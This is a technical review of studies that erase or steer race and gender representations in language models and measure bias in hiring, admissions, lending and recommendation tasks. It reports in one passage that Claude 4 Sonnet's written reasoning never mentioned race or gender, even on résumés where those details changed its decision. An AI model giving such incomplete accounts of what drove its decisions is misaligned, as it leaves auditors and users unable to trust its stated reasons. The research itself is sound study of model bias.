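The number of directions removed probably explains why fine-grained word classes passed the control in 2020 and failed it in 2025. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 765 random directions leaves almost nothing, while removing 585 left BERT with more than half its accuracy. Mean projection and LEACE remove far fewer directions and passed the control for all three properties.

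They also did better when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the erased property back. Accuracy then reached 96.6% to 96.8% in every case, compared with only 87.1% for grammatical role and 92.2% for fine word classes after INLP. The higher figures exceed the original 94% because the extra label and the retraining raise accuracy on their own. Elazar and colleagues gained 3 to 4 points from them without erasing anything.

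With a protected attribute, the goal is instead to remove only the gap between groups and keep the model's abilities. Random controls matter just as much here, because disturbing the model may also make it look less biased. *CogBias* (2026), which studied cognitive biases rather than protected attributes, compared learned steering directions with 100 random ones. The random directions lowered the bias scores about as much in all eight combinations of direction and model. Where the difference was largest, the learned direction lowered the score by 0.116 and the random ones by 0.087. Each test used only 50 samples per type of bias, so it could have missed a modest advantage for the learned directions.

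### Erasing race from admissions and hiring decisions

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) applied erasure to two small language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models read short invented profiles and gave a yes-or-no decision on admitting a student or hiring an applicant. Only the name suggested the applicant's race. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made the bias worse or led it to reject nearly everyone.

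Nguyen and Tan gave each profile a name from each of four racial groups and calculated

bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions,

with yes as 1 and no as 0. One profile contributes 0 if all four decisions agree, about 43 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.5 for admissions therefore means that the name changed the decision on 27% to 31% of profiles.

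The researchers looked for where Gemma represents race by testing effects on its answer, rather than by training a probe. They searched the representation at the prompt's last token for a part that, when copied from one applicant's run into another's, would change the answer just as swapping the names would. The best 500-dimensional part of the 2,048-dimensional representation did this in 85% of admissions tests, at layer 10, and in 84% of hiring tests, at layer 12.

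They then tried two ways to erase race. Race averaging replaces this part of the representation with its average across applicants of all races, much as affine editing sets a component to a reference point. Race projection sets the same part to zero. For comparison, they also averaged the whole representation and projected out 500 random dimensions.

| Edit to Gemma | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted |
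|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55% | 8.6 | 64% |
| Race averaging | 5.8 | 60% | 5.3 | 67% |
| Race projection | 2.6 | 63% | 0 | 0% |
| Averaging everything | 11.9 | 55% | 29.3 | 41% |
| Random projection | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Race averaging lowered the bias score by 58% for admissions and 38% for hiring. After the edit, the applicant's name still changed about one in eight admissions decisions, and the racial gap reversed. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants before the edit, and 58% of white applicants and 63% of Black applicants after it.

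The zeros in the table come from a model that rejects everyone, so the bias score is informative only alongside the acceptance rate. This collapse also makes the random projection a poor control for race averaging. Averaging within a random 500-dimensional part would be a closer match, but the comparison does not include it.

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the race representation found in admissions also works on hiring, on admissions profiles laid out as a bulleted list, and on admissions profiles that state the applicant's race. The last two columns give the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

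| New setting | Bias score, no edit | Race averaging | Random projection | Acceptance, race averaging | Acceptance, random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 | +6 |
| Bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 | +23 |
| Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +21 | −5 |

Only the transfer to hiring looks like a success, because it lowered the bias score by 63% and the acceptance rate stayed similar. But random projection lowered the score by 46% in the same setting, so much of the improvement may have come from disturbing the model. With the bulleted list, race averaging led Gemma to reject almost everyone. With race stated, race averaging greatly reduced the bias, but averaging the whole representation did about as well, with a score of 5.1.

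The random projections had erratic effects. In the earlier tests they led Gemma to reject everyone, while here, at layer 11, they raised acceptance by 23 points in one setting. A reliable control would need many random draws. In Llama, race averaging reduced the bias by 32% for admissions but failed for hiring, and the race representation did not carry over usefully to new settings.

### Résumé screening with realistic company details

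The strongest evidence that erasure can work comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). They gave larger models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview the candidate. Versions of each résumé differed only in details, such as the name and pronouns, that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

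The four open-weight models had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In these more realistic prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white and female over male candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

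The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity statements from the careers page, so those statements were not the cause. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision depended on the demographic details, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Like their study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that language models favour female and Black candidates. It also finds that they penalise disabled candidates. Gao, Jiang and Yan measured smaller racial gaps in the same direction in 2026.

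A test of erasure needs a gap to begin with, which rules out the simple prompts here and the mortgage decisions that Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied. In the realistic settings, Karvonen and Marks edited the four open-weight models as follows:

1. Run the model on a separate set of short synthetic scenarios about people of different races and genders, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
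2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a large spread do not dominate. This gives one direction for race and one for gender at each layer.
3. While the model reads a résumé and answers, move the component along each direction to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer and every token position.

The gaps typically fell below 1 point, and always below 2.5. This held for different companies and under the strict selection rule, even though the directions came from text quite unlike a résumé.

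The edit also worked when a proxy signalled race. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap. Differences in the colleges' prestige may also have contributed to the gap, but the race directions came from the separate scenarios, so the edit's success suggests that the models were responding to race.

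Karvonen and Marks achieved this without guaranteeing linear erasure. They calculate each direction from rescaled numbers but remove it from the original ones, which generally leaves some difference between the groups' averages. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the direction is proportional to (1, 0.5), and removing it leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.4). A linear probe might therefore still detect race in a model whose decisions hardly depend on it.

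The table shows side effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the share of candidates accepted. Each cell gives the figure before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% / 79.8% | 86.9% / 85.5% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% / 75.2% | 95.2% / 94.9% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
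| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% / 76.2% | 92.8% / 94.6% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% / 69.5% | 85.6% / 84.9% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B. If an edit only moves two equally large groups to a shared acceptance rate between their old ones, the overall rate changes by at most half the gap. Half of the largest gap is 6 points, but this model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit therefore also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

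The main results don't include a control that edits random directions, so they don't show how much of the improvement any similar disturbance would bring. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for Mistral and Gemma 2, though, because their MMLU scores and their decisions under simple prompts barely changed.

The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lack detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so the commercial models appear only in the tests for bias.

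### A case in which the output difference grew

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing gender could make outputs differ more. Its benchmark, FairGap, asks language models to recommend films, books or games. Each prompt lists up to 20 items that a user liked and asks for ten new titles. The prompts come in pairs that are identical except for one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man".

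FairGap measures the difference between the two lists with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

list difference = 1 − (Σ 0.9^(d−1) · A_d) / (Σ 0.9^(d−1)), for d from 1 to 10,

where A_d is the share of titles that the first d places of both lists have in common. Identical lists score 0, and lists with no title in common score 1. (The published formula lacks the division by the sum of the weights, and two identical lists would then score 0.35. Several published scores are lower than that, so the actual calculation presumably included it.)

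The internal shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the two prompts, so it is 0 when the representations point in the same direction. Lu and colleagues measure it at the last token of each prompt and average it over layers at four depths, giving more weight to layers where a probe predicts the attribute well.

To erase gender, they took the difference between the average representations of the two kinds of prompt. They chose the five layers where these averages were furthest apart and set the component along the difference to zero. They did this only while the model read the prompt, not while it wrote the list. The table shows the three cases they measured:

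| Model and items | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | List difference before | List difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, films | 0.00683 | 0.00092 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 0.00324 | 0.00194 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.00014 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

Lu and colleagues calculated a 7.8-fold drop in the internal shift in Qwen3 32B, but the weighted overlap between the two lists also fell, from 64% to 24%. For books, the internal shift fell only 1.7-fold, but the lists still diverged. Part of the drop in the internal shift is built into the method, because the edit deletes the average difference between the prompts, and the internal shift measures how much they differ.

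Lu and colleagues tabulate six cases, but they measured only three, all about gender and all from the Qwen family. They estimated the other three by assuming a 7.8-fold reduction in the internal shift and a rise in the list difference, so those estimates can't confirm the pattern. The table also shows a modest improvement from better prompts, but in each measured case the figure is exactly 5% below the original, the same reduction they assumed for their estimates.

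Even these three cases lack the controls that would show why the lists diverged. Lu and colleagues report no edits along random directions and no repeated runs. Repeating the edit with random directions or slightly different wording would help, but repeating the same run would add little, because the models always chose the most likely next token. They also measured how well the original recommendations matched each user's favourite genres, but do not give this figure for the edited models, so it is unclear whether the edited lists were still sensible. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest that the edit destabilised how the models generated recommendations.

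Another useful comparison would be between two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail, because recommendation lists seem sensitive to wording in general. When Lu and colleagues rephrased the ages in their age test, for instance from "in their 20s" and "in their 50s" to exact ages, the list difference in Llama fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Some of the difference between the lists for women and men may also reflect small changes in the text rather than the model's treatment of gender.

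In the unedited models, internal shifts predicted list differences only weakly. For 54 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, Lu and colleagues found correlations across users of −0.15 to 0.38. But the correlation depends on where one measures the shift. For gender and films in Llama, it was −0.24 at the words that state the gender, 0.06 at the last token and 0.18 with the shift averaged over the whole prompt. The weak correlation may therefore partly reflect an imprecise measure of what matters inside the model.

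### What could reconcile these results

The three studies differ in almost every relevant respect:

| Study | Where they edited | New value of the component | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Every layer, every token | Midpoint | Yes or no | Gap below 2.5 points |
| Nguyen and Tan | One layer, last token | Average or zero | Yes or no | Bias roughly halved by averaging, poor transfer |
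| Lu and colleagues | Five layers, prompt tokens | Zero | List of ten titles | Lists differed more |

One likely explanation is that the edits differed in coverage. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and the newly written tokens, which left few routes around the edit. In the FairGap experiment, most layers kept their original information about the sentence that states the user's gender, so attention heads in those layers, including layers before the first edit, could still read that sentence as the model wrote each title. Partial coverage explains why gender still had an effect, but not why the effect grew.

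The value the component is set to may explain some of the growth. Setting a component to zero generally disturbs the representation more than moving it to the midpoint. In early trials by Karvonen and Marks, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring test, zeroing race also led Gemma to reject every applicant. But in their admissions test, zeroing removed more of the bias than averaging did.

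The type of output also affects whether a remaining trace of gender is visible. A yes-or-no answer changes only if the edit moves the model across a threshold, so a small trace often has no visible effect. A list has more chances to change. If the trace has a 5% chance of changing any one choice, at least one of ten independent choices changes 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Real choices are not independent, because each title influences those that follow, so an early change can alter the rest of the list.

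The measures also count different things. Karvonen and Marks report the difference between two groups' interview rates, so changes in opposite directions cancel. FairGap counts every difference between two recommendation lists, whichever group benefits, and often neither list is better. Nguyen and Tan's bias score also counts every changed decision. The low gaps in the résumé study therefore show that the models no longer systematically favoured one group, but individual decisions may still have depended on the name.

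Finally, an edit can disturb information other than the attribute. *Wring Out the Bias* (2026) reports that projecting a concept out of models that combine images and text removes the targeted bias but can strengthen biases nobody had considered. It proposes instead rotating the representation within a small subspace, to change its relation to other concepts as little as possible.

A more selective edit can fail too. Shan and Mueller reduced stereotypes about professions in Gemma 2 9B by removing sparse autoencoder features chosen for their estimated effect on the answer. Choosing features the same way increased bias when the task was to associate groups with levels of education. Removing features chosen for their correlation with the group worked better on that task.

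None of the three erasure studies applied both kinds of edit to the same model and measured both kinds of output, so they can't show which of these explanations matters most. Adding yes-or-no questions and random directions to the FairGap experiment would distinguish between several of the explanations.

### Erasing an attribute is not the same as changing it

Amnesic probing treats the change after erasing a property as a measure of how much a model relies on it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIBERTy* that erasure represents the absence of a concept. This makes sense for a symptom, which a patient may or may not have, but it is a problem for attributes such as gender, where a change is from one value to another.

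A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a model represents gender with a number z, which is −1 for women and 1 for men, and erasure sets it to 0. The table shows three ways in which later layers might use z:

| Output | Woman, z = −1 | Man, z = 1 | Erased, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| \|z\| | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, women and men get the same output, so a counterfactual pair would reveal no bias. But erasure changes everyone's output from 1 to 0, so amnesic probing would suggest that the model relies on gender. In the third row, erasure leaves women's output unchanged and lowers men's output to the women's level.

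LIBERTy tests how well different methods estimate the effect of changing a concept. Toker and colleagues had a language model write texts from a specified causal model, then rewrite them to reflect a change in one concept and its consequences. They compared the resulting change in a classifier's prediction with each method's estimate. Because of the problem with absence, they used LEACE only for symptoms in posts about illness, and not for race or gender in job applications.

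Even on symptoms, LEACE had an average error of 0.65, where 0 is perfect, and ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 46% of the time. The best method, which looks for a similar real example with the other value of the concept, had an error of 0.36 and ranked the effects correctly 75% of the time. Asking a language model to edit the text did about as badly as LEACE. The comparison is slightly uneven because LEACE covered only three of the five classifiers, as it requires access to internal activations.

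This is a bigger problem when erasure is used to measure bias than when it is used to remove bias. In all three rows of the table, women and men get the same output after erasure, which is what an engineer wants. But that output could be the one women used to get, the one men used to get, or neither. An employer using the edited Gemma 3 12B would have to reset its hiring threshold, because the edit closed most of the gap but raised the share of candidates accepted from 54% to 67%.

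## Can outputs be fair while the attribute is still active inside the model?

A model can give two groups the same decisions while its layers still represent them differently. That internal difference may be harmless, or it could change decisions under other conditions. Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann investigated this in May 2026 using mortgage applications.

### Equal approval rates and a growing internal difference

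Google's Gemma 3 12B had to approve or deny each loan application in 1,500 pairs written for the experiment. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name. The model's margin, which is its score for "approve" minus its score for "deny", did not differ measurably between the groups either.

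Tripathy and Buckmann then took the representation at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the white-name version from the Black-name version, and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the resulting vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, learns not to use it, and shrinks it at the end as a fail-safe.

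The lengths alone are weak evidence for this, because the whole residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the stream's average length rose from about 9 to 942 in a small Llama model. In Gemma, the difference vector was about 1% of the size of the representation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so the two grew at about the same rate between those layers. Most current language models also normalise the stream before each layer uses it. A layer's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains.

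Normalisation may also explain the drop in the last layer. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes how such models normalise the stream once more just before computing the output. If Tripathy and Buckmann measured the last layer after this step, both representations would be much shorter, and so would the difference between them. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, fell slightly in the last layer, so the paired representations pointed in slightly more different directions there. If the layer were removing the racial difference, we would expect their directions to become more similar.

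### Steering decisions with the difference vector

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered Gemma in both directions on 100 pairs, adding up to 40 times the difference vector. Before steering, Gemma had approved 32 applicants with white names and 31 with Black names.

| Applicants | Direction of the push | Possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Towards Black names | Approve to deny | Nearly all 32 flipped |
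| Black names, approved | Towards white names | Approve to deny | Little |
| White names, denied | Towards Black names | Deny to approve | Little |
| Black names, denied | Towards white names | Deny to approve | Much weaker |

The push worked in layers 18 to 24 at the highest strengths, but not in early or late layers. Tripathy and Buckmann call the result an asymmetric latent bias. They reason that a model that treated race symmetrically would give similar results in the first two rows, and similar results in the last two.

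However, a symmetric effect would explain the first three rows. If a push towards Black names lowers everyone's margin and a push towards white names raises it by the same amount, approved applicants with white names are denied. Approved applicants with Black names and denied applicants with white names keep their decisions. Only the last row is unexpected, because denied applicants with Black names should now be approved. They may have started further from the threshold. Gemma denied more than two thirds of all applications, some with very low credit scores, so the push may have been too small to reverse these denials. Comparing applicants whose margins were equally far from zero would show whether the effect is symmetric.

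Two further tests suggest that the signal matters. Steering at the late layers had little effect, so the researchers added the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24 instead. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a multiplier of only 10, and those from layers 44 and 46 flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the late difference is a usable racial signal rather than accumulated noise. In a placebo test, they built difference vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions.

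### How large the pushes were

The difference vector is about 1% of the size of the representation, so multiplying it by 40 produces a push of roughly 40% of the representation's size. The average effect of actually swapping names corresponds to a multiplier of 1, and the smallest multiplier tested was 5. Suppose an approval has a margin of 2 and a multiplier of 40 is just enough to overturn it. If the margin changes linearly with the multiplier, the ordinary difference between names moves it by 2 / 40 = 0.05, which would matter only to applicants almost exactly at the threshold.

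The output may not change linearly as the difference inside the model is amplified. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(s − 10), where s is 0 for a white name and 1 for a Black name. The unit outputs zero for every real applicant. If a researcher multiplies the difference by 40, s becomes 40 for a Black name, and the unit outputs 30 and may reverse the decision. The experiment would then have activated a unit that has no effect on ordinary decisions.

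Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can activate dormant pathways and produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To test how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added pathways to four language models that were inactive on all ordinary test prompts. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When they searched for the direction that best changed the pronoun, 81% to 100% of the successful changes relied mainly on the added pathways, except where they had kept every neuron within its normal range.

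The problem seems less common in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia depended on neurons outside their natural range, but in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of the successes from one restricted search on a grammar task did. In the planted-pathway tests, Liu and Chen multiplied average differences by at most 5, so their results are only weak evidence that a multiplier of 40 would avoid the problem.

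The late-layer vectors raise the same concern. If the residual stream is ten times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, a vector that is 1% of its length at layer 46 is 10% of its length at layer 24. Multiplying that vector by 10 makes it as long as the entire representation at layer 24. The late vectors may therefore have worked better because they were longer. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would test this.

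The placebo is also a limited control because its vector is short. Differences between names in the same group have no common direction, so they largely cancel when averaged. When both vectors are multiplied by 40, the placebo therefore gives a much weaker push than the racial vector. The placebo shows that names from different groups produce a larger consistent difference, but not that an equally long vector in an unrelated direction would leave decisions unchanged. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report testing such a vector. Without that test, even the asymmetry is hard to interpret, because almost any long vector will tend to move the margin one way when added and the other way when subtracted.

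*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the models almost always used neutral language when asked to describe the person. When forced to guess the gender, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, even though the middle layers associated those pictures with women. Adding a female direction in the middle of the network flipped a male guess to female, but adding a matched random vector did not. The association with women also faded in the late layers of a model that had not been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning therefore did not create the pattern, although it seems to have strengthened it.

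The mortgage study doesn't establish whether instruction tuning reduced the racial signal's influence on Gemma's decisions, because the version without that tuning approved every application.

### Other models, and the search for a race feature

Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also made equal decisions while the difference vector grew across their layers. In Qwen, steering worked in later layers and mainly flipped decisions for applicants with Black names, the reverse of Gemma. The two models may have learned opposite associations, or the direction in which strong steering flips decisions may be more or less arbitrary. In Llama, steering gave no reliable result. In the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers was below 50%, so steering had disrupted the model's ability to answer.

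Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race among the features of sparse autoencoders at four of Gemma's layers. They ranked the features by how much their activation differed between Black and white names after accounting for credit score, income and the other details. None of the top features was recognisably related to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it.

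Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied the same method to hospital notes in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They found a feature in two Gemma 2 models that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients whom the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, although the models then described 80% to 100% of the patients as white. This comparison is more informative than the mortgage placebo because both interventions demonstrably changed the race the models attributed to patients. Ahsan and Wallace had less success using the feature to reduce bias in realistic clinical tasks.

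### Does the hidden signal matter in ordinary use?

Tripathy and Buckmann also report that adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning, like steering, could make Gemma discriminate, so equal approval rates in one test do not guarantee equal treatment after someone changes the system. The researchers therefore want auditors to examine internal representations as well as decisions.

Ordinary changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks tested Gemma 3 12B and other models on résumés, and found that adding realistic company details widened racial gaps that were small with simpler prompts. This is more direct evidence that fair decisions can be fragile, because nobody altered the activations. But those gaps favoured Black candidates, while steering the same model towards Black names in the mortgage test led to denials. These results can both be right because hiring and lending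 are different tasks, but steering in one task may not predict who is disadvantaged in another.

Whether outputs are equal also depends on how the prompt reveals race and what it asks for. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the mortgage applicant's race and asked several open models to recommend an interest rate. With a short prompt, three of them recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by at least the 0.131-point gap an earlier study found in real loans, while a fourth, Command R, favoured Black applicants by a wider margin. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested 24 model configurations on 50 cases written by clinicians and found no racial or sex gap that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

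Sometimes a signal in the representation seems to have no effect on the output. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B predicted the name's gender with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name had no significant effect on the length, complexity or style of the text. However, the output results appear to come from GPT-4, so the study doesn't quite show both findings in the same model.

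Wording did affect the replies. Van Koevering and Field had each request rewritten in two versions, one with features that women use more often on average, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and one without them. The first version got plainer and less formal replies, and the probe could distinguish the two with up to 98.8% accuracy. An audit that swapped only the names would have found no gender gap. The mortgage applications also varied only the name.

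### When less awareness of race comes with more bias

If a model keeps its decisions fair by recognising race and then discounting it, weakening its representation of race could do harm. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment, the training meant to make models helpful and harmless, can do harm in this way. They tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment with two kinds of question. For the explicit questions, they asked the model whether it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". For the implicit ones, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

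Alignment lowered the rate of biased answers to explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit questions, the share of answers that linked "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral). When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the two colour words, the aligned model's rate was 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues tested how a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, interpreted "black" and "white" by copying the words' activations into a prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the unaligned model were nearly neutral. The researchers suggest that the aligned model fails to recognise race in ambiguous prompts, so its safeguards do not engage. In support of this, replacing the words' activations with ones from an explicitly racial context lowered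 the aligned 8B model's implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to read the words as racial lowered the bias to 42.4%.

The ambiguity of "black" weakens this evidence. If the model represents "black" as a colour, it may link the word with guilt because of expressions about darkness rather than associations with people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. The low rate for names suggests that the problem may not arise when a prompt clearly refers to people. The fine-tuning examples also consisted of statements about racial inequality, so they may have trained the model to give cautious answers as well as to detect race. The result is still a reason for caution about erasure, because removing race information before it reaches later layers could also disable whatever those layers do to prevent a biased answer.

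### Telling a model to ignore an attribute, and withholding it

Removing a cue from the input leaves the network nothing to neutralise. With suppression, the attribute enters the network, and later computation has to neutralise it for every applicant and every wording, perhaps through paths that cancel each other out or by not using the signal at all.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus a blind version that mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured how far the model's answer to each of the 520 versions was from its answer to the blind version of the same scenario.

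The distance is in logits, which are logarithms of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8, which would move a probability from 50% to either 79% or 21%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
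| Consider only a redacted copy shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones on average, even though the average differences between groups partly shrank. With the redacted copy, the group differences were no longer statistically significant. To see how both can happen, suppose the blind answer is 1.0, and the answers for a woman and a man are 0.8 and 1.4. The gap is 0.6 and the average distance from the blind answer is 0.3. If an instruction moves both answers to 3.0, the gap disappears but the distance rises to 2.0. Neither person is now at a disadvantage because of gender, but the model is more lenient than it would be without gender in its input.

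Part of the distance may come from the instructions. The blind prompts apparently did not include them, and an extra sentence about discrimination could make a model say "yes" more often whether or not the prompt states a person's race. Adding the same sentence to the blind prompts would separate this effect from any remaining influence of the attribute. Either way, telling these models to disregard an attribute did not reproduce the decisions they made without it.

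Withholding the information worked better. When Christian and Mazor showed each model the answer from a second copy of itself that had seen only the blind version, both models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. Withholding is simpler for the mortgage applications because a lender can leave the name out of the prompt, but other cues, such as the county or the applicant's writing style, would remain.

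Redaction also has to be thorough. Christian and Mazor let the models decide whether to consult a blind copy, and had them write the prompt for it. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted the copy in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Gendered pronouns remained in 78% of Qwen's prompts and 33% of GPT-4.1's.

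## Can unfair paths be cut while legitimate ones are kept?

Erasure is meant to remove all of a protected attribute's influence, which makes sense only if all of it is unfair. In the classic counterexample, a dataset of 4,526 applicants to graduate programmes at Berkeley, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, attribute the gap to women applying more often to departments with low admission rates. To equalise the overall rates, a model would have to favour women within departments or move places between departments. Whether it should do so depends on whether the influence of sex through department choice is acceptable.

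### Effects along chosen paths

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it influences. The paths in earlier sections ran through a network's weights, but these run through facts about people and institutions, for instance from sex to choice of department to admission. Path-specific fairness forbids the protected attribute from affecting the decision along paths people judge unfair and permits effects along the others.

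Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, use the example of hiring for a construction job. Sex could affect the decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They consider the test reasonable for this job and the other two influences unfair. Suppose the employer's scores follow these equations, where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the numbers are invented:

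children = 1 + 0.5·woman + other causes

test = 60 − 8·woman + other causes

score = 0.5·test − 2·children − 3·woman

| Path | Average effect of being a woman | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → score | −3 | Unfair |
| Sex → children → score | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 | Unfair |
| Sex → test → score | −8 × 0.5 = −4 | Legitimate |
| All paths | −8 | |

The unfair effect is −4. In general, it is the difference between two averages:

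E[score(woman, children as for a woman, test as for a man)] − E[score(man)].

These are the same direct and indirect effects as in causal mediation analysis, but researchers can't rerun a person's life with a different sex, so they have to estimate the effects by comparing different people. An unmeasured cause of both the number of children and the hiring decision could make the effects impossible to estimate. Nabi and Shpitser argue that it is then better to admit failure than to apply a correction that may preserve the discrimination.

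If people judge every path unfair, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. Some paths are also hard to judge. In Nabi and Shpitser's diagram, having children also affects the strength test, so someone has to decide whether the path from sex through having children and then the test is fair.

### Removing only the unfair effect

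Chiappa and Gillam correct the variables that lie on unfair paths. For example, a woman with two children and a test result of 56 originally scores 28 − 4 − 3 = 21, losing 4 points for her children and 3 directly for her sex. The correction recalculates her record as if she were a man, but only along the unfair paths. This changes her number of children to 1.5, removes the direct deduction and raises her score to 25. A man with the same "other causes" would score 29, and the remaining difference of 4 comes from the test. Parents of either sex still lose points for having children, because the correction removes only the part of that penalty that sex causes.

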